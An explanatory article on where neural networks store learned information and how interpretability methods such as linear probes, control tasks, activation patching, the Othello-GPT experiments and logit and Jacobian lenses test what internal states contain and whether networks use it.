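# Inspecting stored representations in neural networks: what interpretability methods reveal about learned memory

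## Where does a neural network keep what it has learned?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers automatically. It starts from random values, then repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error in each output and shifts every number slightly to reduce that error. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, is trained to predict the next piece of a text. Afterwards it can name capital cities and finish well-known poems, yet it contains no file of facts that a person could open and read. Interpretability research tries to establish what a network has learned by examining its internal numbers as well as its answers. The findings depend heavily on which numbers are examined, because a network holds information in several places and for very different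 lengths of time.

### Weights, activations and the transformer

A neural network's adjustable numbers are called *weights*, or parameters. Training sets them, and in most deployed systems they then stay the same across users and questions. *Activations* are the numbers the network computes from a particular input while producing its output. A typical layer multiplies a list of incoming numbers (a vector) by a matrix of weights, then applies a simple non-linear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The same weights therefore produce different activations for "Paris" and "Rome", and these activations are lost when the computation ends unless something saves them.

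Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. Each layer reads this vector, called the *residual stream*, and adds its output to it.

Attention layers move information between positions. They compute a query, a key and a value from the residual stream at each position, then compare the current query with the keys of earlier positions and add up the corresponding values, giving more weight to better matches. Feed-forward layers work on each position separately. In *The AI Hippocampus*, a survey of memory in language models, Jia, Li and colleagues (2026) write such a layer as f(x·Kᵀ)·V. The layer compares the input vector x with a list of fixed keys K, then adds up the fixed values in V, weighting each by how strongly x activates its key. This is why many researchers treat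 these layers as the place where facts are stored.

### Three stores

A neural network's weights are its long-term store. Its activity during one input is a second store, and part of that activity is kept a little longer than the rest. A transformer writes one token at a time, so the system saves the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a *KV cache* to avoid recomputing them at every step. The cache grows with the text, and the system normally discards it when the session ends.

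Some networks also have a memory that they rewrite while they run. A recurrent model keeps a *recurrent state*, a fixed-size block of numbers that it updates at each token instead of storing the whole past. Other designs use *fast weights*, the weights of a small module that keeps learning from recent input during use. According to *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a KV cache preserves each token in fine detail but grows with the text, while a recurrent state can cover a very long text in bounded space but loses detail in the compression.

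Surveys classify these forms of memory differently. Jia and colleagues use the term "implicit memory" only for information embedded in the weights. They also cite Li and others (2025), who count the weights as long-term memory and group hidden states with the KV cache as short-term memory. Zhoubian and colleagues exclude the fixed weights from their taxonomy and group the recurrent state with the KV cache because both are by-products of ordinary computation. For inspecting the contents, it is more useful to distinguish memories by whether each item has its own slot. An ordinary KV cache has separate entries for each position, so an analyst can at least tell at which token an entry arose. A recurrent state and fast weights combine every new item into the same numbers, as ordinary weights do with a whole training set.

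Systems built around language models may also keep notes in plain text. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, call this token-level memory. They distinguish it from parametric memory, which is stored in weights, and latent memory, which consists of internal vectors. Of the three, only the plain-text notes can be read directly.

### An associative memory worked by hand

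Kohonen's correlation matrix memory is a small example of how several items can be stored in the same numbers. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, trace key-value memory back to this design, one of the earliest formal models of its kind. It stores pairs, each made of a key (the address) and a value (the content). To write a pair, one multiplies every entry of the value by every entry of the key and adds the resulting matrix to the memory matrix. To read, one multiplies the memory matrix by a query.

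Take two pairs:

- k₁ = (1, 0) with v₁ = (1, 0)
- k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) with v₂ = (0, 1)

The matrix for k₁ and v₁ is [[1, 0], [0, 0]]. The matrix for k₂ and v₂ is [[0, 0], [0.6, 0.8]]. Their sum is the whole memory:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ = [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]]

Querying W with k₁ returns (1, 0.6) instead of v₁ = (1, 0). The extra 0.6 comes from v₂, weighted by the overlap between the keys, k₁·k₂ = 0.6. In general, the memory returns a sum of all its stored values, each weighted by the dot product of its key and the query. Items can be retrieved without interference only if their keys are perpendicular, and two dimensions allow only two such keys.

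Attention computes the same kind of blend but first passes the matches through a softmax, a function that turns them into positive shares adding up to 1 and can exaggerate the gap between a good match and a poor one. If the query is ten times k₁, attention with the usual scaling gives v₁ a share of about 0.94 and v₂ about 0.06. But attention has to keep every key and value. Gershman and colleagues explain that removing the softmax turns attention into a fast-weight memory, which can combine all the pairs into one matrix like W.

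The collapse matters more for inspection than the leak does, because different pairs can produce the same W. If the system had instead stored the key (1, 0) with the value (1, 0.6) and the key (0, 1) with the value (0, 0.8), the matrices would be [[1, 0], [0.6, 0]] and [[0, 0], [0, 0.8]], and their sum would again be [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]]. In that case, the answer (1, 0.6) would be a perfect recall of what was written, with no leak. Infinitely many other sets of pairs also produce this W, since one can mix the keys in any reversible way and undo the mixing in the values. An analyst therefore cannot determine the pairs from W alone, but can solve for the values exactly if the two keys are also known.

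The problem also arises outside toy models. Gershman and colleagues review a theorem by Irie and others about linear layers, the matrix multiplications inside almost every network. After training by gradient descent, the standard method, the weights of such a layer equal their starting values plus a sum of products, one for each training step, with the input as key and the error signal as value. Gershman and colleagues conclude that these layers never forget a training input, although access to it may be lost for a time. That is true if every term in the sum is kept separate, but the finished layer contains only the total. If one step stores a value under some key and a later step stores its negative under the same key, the two cancel and leave no trace in the total.

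### Features and superposition

Activations also encode many things in the same numbers. Much of interpretability rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a property of its input as a direction in its activation space. Such a direction is called a *feature*, and the activation vector is roughly the sum of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. Early evidence came from word vectors, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the one for "queen". *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes how later work extended the idea to properties such as truthfulness, sentiment and refusal in large language models.

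To read off a feature, one takes the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction. Perpendicular features do not affect each other's readings, but a space of d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs to represent far more features than that. In the proposed solution, called *superposition*, the network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap somewhat. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) demonstrated this in small ReLU networks with synthetic data. Given two dimensions and five features that were rarely active, a network arranged the five directions as a regular pentagon.

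Superposition is useful only if features that interfere with each other are rarely active together. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions have a dot product of about 0.31, and directions further apart have −0.81. If one feature is active at strength 1, its own reading is 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the other two are negative. Subtracting 0.31 and setting negative numbers to zero leaves only the active feature. If two features that are not neighbours are active together, each reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the inactive feature between them reads 0.62, so the same procedure picks out the inactive feature instead.

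Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, find that the squared overlap between packed vectors shrinks in inverse proportion to the dimension. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by only about 1/64. *Representational Capacity* (2026) points out that the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the dimension.

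*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first released in 2024, reports extracting millions of features from Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, orders of magnitude more than the model has dimensions. Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in four families of openly available language models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis, and this caution seems right. Researchers set the number of features that the extraction method looks for, so the count cannot by itself show how many the model really has. It is hard to dispute, though, that in practice single neurons often respond to several unrelated properties, so reading a network neuron by neuron gives a muddled picture.

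### How much the weights can hold

Ordinary text is poorly suited to measuring how much a model's weights can store, because the model can predict much of a sentence from general regularities without having stored it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) removed these regularities by training small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, with every token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits of information, so each sequence carries 704 bits, and no sequence helps to predict another.

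After training the model, Morris and colleagues calculated how many bits it would take to encode the same data using the model's predictions. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is 11 bits for a blind guess and close to zero for a memorised token. The number of bits saved across the whole dataset is the amount the model has memorised.

The saving in bits rose with the size of the dataset until it reached a ceiling, which was roughly 3.6 bits per parameter for models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters. A model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 35,600 random sequences. These models used 16-bit arithmetic. Moving to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added precision was not used for storage. Morris and colleagues consider their figures lower bounds,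 because training may not find the best possible weights.

At 3.6 bits each, 8 billion parameters would hold 28.8 billion bits, or about 3.6 gigabytes. This estimate extrapolates the measurement by a factor of 400. If it is even roughly right, a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, an example that Morris and colleagues mention, can store only about 0.002 bits per training token, so it cannot retain all of its training text. It could still hold the plain text of a few thousand novels. A random 20-character password needs about 130 bits, the average capacity of 36 parameters, so limited capacity cannot rule out that a model has stored a small secret.

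The number of bits stored per parameter depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the procedure with random labels and another family of small transformers, and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) used invented facts of the form (Paris, capital_of, France), with the last element picked at random, and looked for the smallest model that could recall them all. On sets of 1,560 facts or more, they measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter. They discuss earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, which also found about 2 bits when the model saw each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times.

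Basareh and colleagues also dispute the idea that the number of facts a network can store grows in proportion to its number of parameters. The width their models needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds because it depends on which parameters are counted. Their largest set had 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, or about 700,000 bits. The smallest model that memorised it had about 316,000 weights in the embedding table, the matrix that gives each token its starting vector, and 4,617 weights elsewhere. If those 4,617 weights held everything, each would have to carry about 150 bits, more than a 32-bit number can hold. Most of the information must therefore be in the table, which grows in proportion to the number of entities. Counting every parameter brings the ratio back to about 2 bits per parameter.

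### Present, decodable, retrievable, used

A capacity figure measures how much a network can store but does not identify what it has stored. Claims that a network has stored something in particular vary in strength, and the phrase "the model knows it" does not show which claim is meant.

Content is *present* in a store if different content would have left detectably different numbers there. It is *decodable* if an outside reader can recover it from an internal state, and *retrievable* if some input leads the network itself to produce it. It is *used* if it affects what the network does with the current input.

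The matrix W from above shows that a network can store a value without retrieving it, or retrieve part of it without using it. If W sits inside a larger network whose other layers only ever send it the query (0.8, −0.6), it returns (0.8, 0), with no trace of v₂, because that query is perpendicular to k₂. The pair is still stored, and an analyst who knows k₂ can use it as the query and get (0.6, 1), which contains v₂ at full strength, but the network itself never retrieves it. If the network instead sends k₁, it gets back (1, 0.6), and anyone can decode the piece of v₂ from the activations. But if the next layer uses only the first number, replacing the 0.6 with any other number would leave the final output the same.

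Whether a feature can be decoded always depends on the decoder. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) separates features in superposition that a linear decoder can recover from those that need a non-linear one. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes the related point, in a formal framework, that a network may represent features linearly even if a linear decoder can't recover them. A simple decoder's failure to find a feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature is absent.

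Information in real models can be decodable without being retrievable. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) lists several studies where researchers read the correct answer from a model's internal states while its output was wrong. It also describes 2025 work by Gekhman and colleagues, who found cases where a model ranked a correct answer above every incorrect one but failed to generate it even after extensive sampling. Morris and colleagues report a similar result for training text. In some of their models, a simple test on the prediction error identified training sequences with a score of 0.97 out of 1, but prompting extracted none of them.

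Whether a model can retrieve a stored fact also depends on how it is prompted. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, either by continuing the text or by answering a direct question added at the end. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four ordinary questions about it, two of them in reverse (asking who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played theirs). GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, both released in 2025, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third without intermediate reasoning. With reasoning, the failures fell to 11 or 12%.

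Calderon and colleagues present this as a contrast between storage and access. But their test of storage also relies on retrieval, using a very generous cue, so a fact that fails the test may still be in the weights. The result is solid evidence that a model may have stored a fact even if it answers incorrectly once or several times. It does not establish how much a model stores that no cue tried so far can retrieve.

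To establish that a network uses a piece of information, a researcher has to change the internal state and see whether the output changes with it. Decoding the information or getting a correct answer to some other prompt is not enough, because neither shows that the information affects the output.

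## How can you test whether an internal state contains something, and whether the network uses it?

In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, who studies neural networks at Northeastern University, reduces much of his field to asking what information a network's internal activity carries and which of that information the network uses. Researchers look for information with probes, which don't change the network, and test whether the network uses it by intervening.

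### Fitting a linear probe

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from a network's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's activations distinguish past-tense sentences from present-tense ones. She runs the model on several thousand sentences, saves the residual stream h at the last token of each, always at the same layer, and labels each saved vector 1 for past or 0 for present. She then fits the formula

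p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a vector with as many entries as h, b is a single number, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the sentence is in the past tense. Fitting leaves the language model's weights unchanged and adjusts w and b step by step so that p rises for the past-tense examples and falls for the others.

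With two-dimensional activations and fitted values of w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, the activation (1.5, 0.5) gives w·h + b = 2 and p ≈ 0.88, so the probe predicts "past". The activation (0, 1) gives −1.5 and p ≈ 0.18. The researcher then tests the probe on held-out sentences. If it does well, a linear probe can decode tense from that layer, and w is a candidate for the direction of a "past tense" feature.

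For more than two classes, a linear probe has one weight vector per class and a softmax in place of the sigmoid. A non-linear probe adds one or two layers of neurons between the activation and the answer. Linear probes need so little compute that developers also run them on live traffic.

### What a high score can hide

A probe learns from its labels, so a high score may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network has computed. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied this problem in ELMo, an early recurrent language model. Its probes predicted which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. Many English words nearly always have the same tag, so a probe could identify the word from the activation and memorise its tag, even if the network had computed nothing about grammar.

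Hewitt and Liang built a *control task* to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, used that tag for every occurrence of the word, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the tags. A probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They define a probe's *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
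|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large non-linear probe learned arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones. In a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe of this kind did slightly better on the arbitrary labels (93.0%) than on the real ones (92.3%). Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe was more accurate on the first layer because that layer makes it easier to identify the word.

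A probe can also rely on a shortcut other than word identity. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will have the desired effect when researchers copy it into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed their shuffled counterparts, so they used some information besides position. The average margin was 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

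*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for giving each word one tag everywhere, when a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. It argues that the ideal solver is therefore a pure memoriser and that the task does not resemble natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74% on random tags and would therefore count as the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can encode the labels given the activations, which accounts for the effort of learning them as well as the final accuracy. Selectivity is best understood as a check for one shortcut, memorisation. A low value does not show that the property is missing, since the unselective probe in the table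 read the same activations as the linear one.

### Information the task does not require

A probe can also recover information that is present in the network but that its task doesn't need. *The Cue or not the Cue?*, a 2025 workshop study, examined recurrent networks on a delayed cue-discrimination task, in which the network receives a cue, goes through a delay and then has to react (*Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, 2025). The training cues had only two possible values, so a single bit of memory would have been enough. Linear probes on the activity during the delay nevertheless reconstructed continuous cue values with high fidelity, across a range of conditions and memory mechanisms.

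A network that computes smoothly will tend to turn an intermediate cue into an intermediate state, unless its dynamics push that state towards one of the two it learned in training. The probes indicate that the state did not collapse in this way, but they do not show whether its exact value affects the response. To find out, a researcher would have to change the stored value without moving it across the boundary between the two trained cues, and check whether the response changes.

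### States that determine the whole input

The surplus of information is far larger in transformers. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same activation at the last token, a property called *injectivity*.

The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their last-token activations as a function of the model's weights. The parts of a standard transformer are real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), so this function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a thin curve on a sheet of paper. Some weights do separate the two prompts, for example those with an attention head that copies the first token where they differ, so the function is not zero everywhere. Randomly drawn starting weights therefore have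 zero probability of giving both prompts the same activation. Because there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, the same holds for all pairs at once. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that gradient descent cannot map a set of weights with positive volume into one with zero volume, so training preserves the result.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions, where two different prompts produce the same last-token activation. They compared 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model they tested. They then used an algorithm called SIPIT to turn activations back into text. The activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so SIPIT tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the observed activation, fixes that token and moves on to the next. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from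 the activations of GPT-2 Small in 28 seconds on average. However, SIPIT needs the activations at all positions. The theorem implies that the last activation alone also determines the text, but they leave an efficient method for recovering the text from that activation to future work.

The theorem assumes unlimited precision, but real models round their numbers. A last-token activation of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most 2^65,536 values. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, each token carries up to 17 bits, so there are more possible texts of 3,900 tokens than possible activations, and some of those texts must collide, meaning they produce the same activation. Nearly all of these possible texts are gibberish, so this limit need not show up in tests on ordinary prompts. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found no collisions at full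 precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a small number at 4 bits. The most similar pairs also became harder to tell apart as prompts grew longer. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) describes a different limit, which is that a search over arbitrary input vectors, not just real token sequences, may find an input that reproduces the model's output but has nothing in common with the original.

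If a network is injective, meaning that different prompts always produce different last activations, then saying that a state "contains" some property of the input tells us almost nothing. The last activation would determine even whether the prompt has a prime number of letters, but nobody would conclude that the model represents prime numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the injectivity proof to the model's output probabilities, which would then "contain" the prompt as well. Hewitt and Liang had already noted that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from a lossless encoding. An informative claim therefore has to specify what method recovers the property, how much data that method needs, and whether the network itself uses the property.

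### Causal intervention

In a causal intervention, a researcher changes an internal state during a computation, lets the rest of the network run as usual and compares the result with the original output. Given a probe direction w of length 1, subtracting (w·h)w from the activation h erases its component along w, and subtracting twice as much flips it. If h = (3, 4) and w = (0, 1), erasing gives (3, 0) and flipping gives (3, −4). In *activation patching*, the researcher copies an activation from one run of the network into another. Researchers use a variant called causal tracing to look for the layers involved in recalling facts.

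Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, demonstrates patching on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The prompts have the form "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where "Mary" is the right continuation. Munigety runs two prompts that differ only in the names and, for each run, calculates the difference between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong names. Copying one activation from the first run into the second then shows how far that difference moves towards its value in the first run. This movement, called recovery, is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it closes the whole gap. Patching one attention head (one of the 12 parallel units in each attention layer) gave a recovery of 1.02. Other heads also had positive recoveries, so the values are not shares of a total.

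Munigety then searched the activations for features that respond to one particular name, and found some very selective ones. The score normally averages 3.73, and removing one of these features lowered it by about 0.7. But even with fifteen of them removed at once, the model chose the right name on 98% of the prompts. The more selective features also tended to have less effect on the output. Munigety considers such partial influence typical of real language models, but one task in one small model cannot establish that. The experiment is still a clear example of features that look important from their activity but are dispensable.

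### Othello-GPT

The best-known combination of probing and intervention uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Identifying the legal moves requires knowing the current colour of each disc, which may change many times during a game.

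In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. Its input was only a list of squares, such as "F4", with no board, colours or rules. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games cannot explain this, because when they trained another copy with one of the four possible opening moves excluded, its error rate on sequences it had never seen was still only 0.02%.

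They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%, but never below 25.4% on the untrained network. The comparison matters because even random weights preserve some information about the moves, and a flexible probe might have been able to work out the board from that information, but these probes couldn't.

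To find out whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues edited it. They picked one square, such as E6 with a white disc on it, and shifted the activation in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black. They repeated the edit in each following layer, because later layers also draw on unedited information from earlier moves. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the original colour. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that editing a single layer also had some effect. It attributes the larger effect of editing several layers to the network building up the board across its layers while also using it.

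Li and colleagues compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting every wrong or missing move as an error. The edit reduced the average number of errors per case from 2.68 to 0.12. On altered boards that no legal game could produce, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06, so the network's predictions followed the rules even for boards it had never seen a game reach.

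Li and colleagues concluded that the board representation was non-linear "in an essential way". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that this conclusion depended on how the discs were labelled. When they trained linear probes to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), accuracy rose from 75% to as much as 99.6%.

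The labels make such a difference because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let q be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m × q = 1, at the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). These pairs are opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates them. A linear probe can therefore read m directly but cannot compute the colour from m and q. A probe with a hidden layer can do the multiplication itself.

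The new directions also made the edits simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at every layer and got 0.10 errors per case, about the same as the original method. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02 errors. From about the middle of the game, however, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. Edits to the board still changed the predictions in these late positions, so the network apparently uses the board alongside some shortcut. Later summaries tend to omit this finding. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), for example, describes the model as updating the board and then deriving the legal moves from it.

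### Later tests of the Othello result

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without labelled examples, and found that different models had learned similar features. This makes it less likely that the board representation was peculiar to one small network, or that the probes had learned it from their labels.

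*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares each probe with a *floor*, the accuracy achievable without the computation being tested for. In Othello, the floor is the accuracy of predicting the board from the placement of discs alone, ignoring every change of colour. The linear probe for black and white scores 74.5%, which is below this floor, so its score is not evidence that the network tracks the changes. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" reaches 98.6%, covering 92% of the distance between the floor and a perfect score. The main result of Nanda and colleagues therefore holds under a stricter test than the original.

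*MetaOthello* (2026) studies transformers that learned more than one variant of the rules, and uses probe directions from one variant to edit boards in another. These directions worked nearly as well as the second variant's own, even where the two sets of directions were only moderately similar. A successful edit is therefore good evidence that the network responds to a direction, but weak evidence that the network itself uses that exact direction.

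### Storage by magnitude

Better labels were enough to make a linear probe work on Othello-GPT. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a case where no choice of labels would help. The researchers trained small recurrent networks to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them in order. The smallest networks stored each symbol's position as a magnitude rather than a direction.

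The principle works even with a single number. Suppose A counts as +1 and B as −1, and the first, second and third symbols are multiplied by 1, 0.4 and 0.16. The sequence A, B, A then becomes 1 − 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.76. The sequence can be read back from the signs. 0.76 is positive, so the first symbol is A. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.24, so the second is B. Adding 0.4 leaves 0.16, so the third is A. The sign always gives the next symbol because each symbol's weight is larger than the sum of all later weights.

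A linear probe for the second symbol still fails. The four sequences with A in second place give 1.56, 1.24, −0.44 and −0.76, and the four with B give 0.76, 0.44, −1.24 and −1.56. The two groups alternate along the line, so no single threshold separates them. You have to remove the first symbol before you can read the second, which is why Csordás and colleagues call such codes "onion representations". Their networks do this as they generate output, because each symbol they produce returns as input and lets them subtract it from the state.

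In networks with 64 hidden units, a linear probe recovered only 1% of the sequences, and a general non-linear probe recovered 4%. A probe designed to read and remove one symbol at a time recovered 97%, the same share that the networks repeated correctly. Interventions confirmed the result, since swapping the contents of supposed linear subspaces almost never changed the intended symbol, while adding the difference between two symbols at the right scale succeeded 87% of the time.

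Networks with 512 or more hidden units did use a separate linear subspace for each position. The intervention designed for onion codes also worked on these networks about 95% of the time. As in *MetaOthello*, an edit based on one description of the code can succeed in a network that fits another description better. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that they found onion codes only in very small networks, on a task where symbols come out in a fixed order, and that they did not test whether transformers learn them. The result shows that networks don't always use linear codes, but not how common the exceptions are in large models.

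### Failed probes and misleading interventions

A failed probe shows only that one type of probe, trained on particular labels and limited data, did not recover a property. The linear probe on Othello-GPT failed because of its labels, and the probes on the small recurrent networks failed because of the storage format. Nikolaou and colleagues go further and argue that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". Their theorem supports this for information about the prompt, within the limits of rounding, but it does not apply to knowledge the model would have to supply from its weights.

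A method's failure on one network is more informative if the method succeeds on a comparable network. Csordás and colleagues also trained networks of the same size that did not receive their own output as input, and so could not peel an onion code. The linear probe recovered 89% of the sequences from these networks. Its failure on the original networks was therefore not due to their size or to how the probe was trained, and is evidence against a linear code.

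Interventions can mislead because they may put the network in a state it never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that a wide range of methods often push activations outside their natural distribution. This is sometimes harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers. But suppose a later neuron computes max(0, a − 3), and a never exceeds 2 on real inputs, so the neuron always outputs 0. An edit that raises a to 5 makes it output 2, and the resulting change in the answer depends on a neuron that is never active on real inputs. The paper proposes an added training objective that keeps edited states closer to natural ones, which improved some interventions on synthetic tasks.

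Editing an internal state is most likely to mislead when the only evidence is that the output changed, since a strong enough disturbance changes almost any output. The Othello-GPT experiment is more convincing because the rules of the game determine in advance which moves should be legal after the edit, and an arbitrary disturbance is very unlikely to produce exactly that set.

An intervention that has no effect is also ambiguous, because if a network carries the same information in two places and either is sufficient, erasing one changes nothing. Effects may also depend on the prompts. When Munigety reworded the prompts, patching the strongest attention head still gave a recovery of 0.96, but the effects of the name features shrank substantially, even though the features often still responded to the same names. An intervention on one family of prompts therefore does not show that the network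 uses a feature the same way on others.

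## Can a state be read without deciding in advance what to look for?

A probe can detect only what its training labels describe. One trained to detect past tense reveals nothing else about the activation, and the Othello results show that the wrong labels can even hide a simple code. Other tools take an activation and return a description that nobody specified in advance. A *lens* returns a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary, while a *sparse autoencoder* returns a sum of directions learned from many other activations. Some researchers now argue that both tools are unnecessary because single neurons are already readable.

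### The logit lens

To make a prediction, a transformer normalises (rescales) its last residual-stream vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product with a row is that token's score, or *logit*, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The *logit lens* applies the same normalisation and unembedding to an activation from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers, and needs no training or labels.

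The logit lens works if the middle layer uses the same directions as the last one. Layers only add to the residual stream, so this is roughly true near the end of the network but less true further back. For example, a model might have a residual stream of two numbers and a vocabulary of two words, "the" with the row (1, 0) and "spider" with the row (0, 1). For the middle-layer activation (2, 0.5), the logit lens gives "the" a score of 2 and "spider" a score of 0.5. If a later layer always adds three times the first number to the second, the final vector is (2, 6.5) and the model predicts "spider". The middle-layer activation already determined that prediction, but in a direction that the logit lens reads as "the".

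A variant called the *tuned lens* trains a linear map for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. This helps with directions that change between layers, but it can hide intermediate steps. If "spider" is only a step on the way to the answer "8", training pushes the map to output "8" instead of "spider".

### Deriving the Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, corrects the logit lens by measuring how activations affect later words. Let h_ℓ,t be the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and let h_final,t′ be the last layer's vector at the same position or a later one. If a small change δ is added to h_ℓ,t, the final vector changes by approximately

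(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

The expression in brackets is a *Jacobian*, a matrix whose entries are the rates at which each number in the final vector changes with each number in the activation. In the two-number example, it is [[1, 0], [3, 1]]. Multiplying the result by W_U gives the effect on every word's score.

A real network has a different Jacobian for every prompt, because attention and the non-linear functions depend on the context. The researchers therefore average it over positions t, over all positions t′ from t onwards, and over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text:

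J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, then reads an activation h from layer ℓ as

softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

One fixed matrix therefore replaces all the remaining layers. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens.

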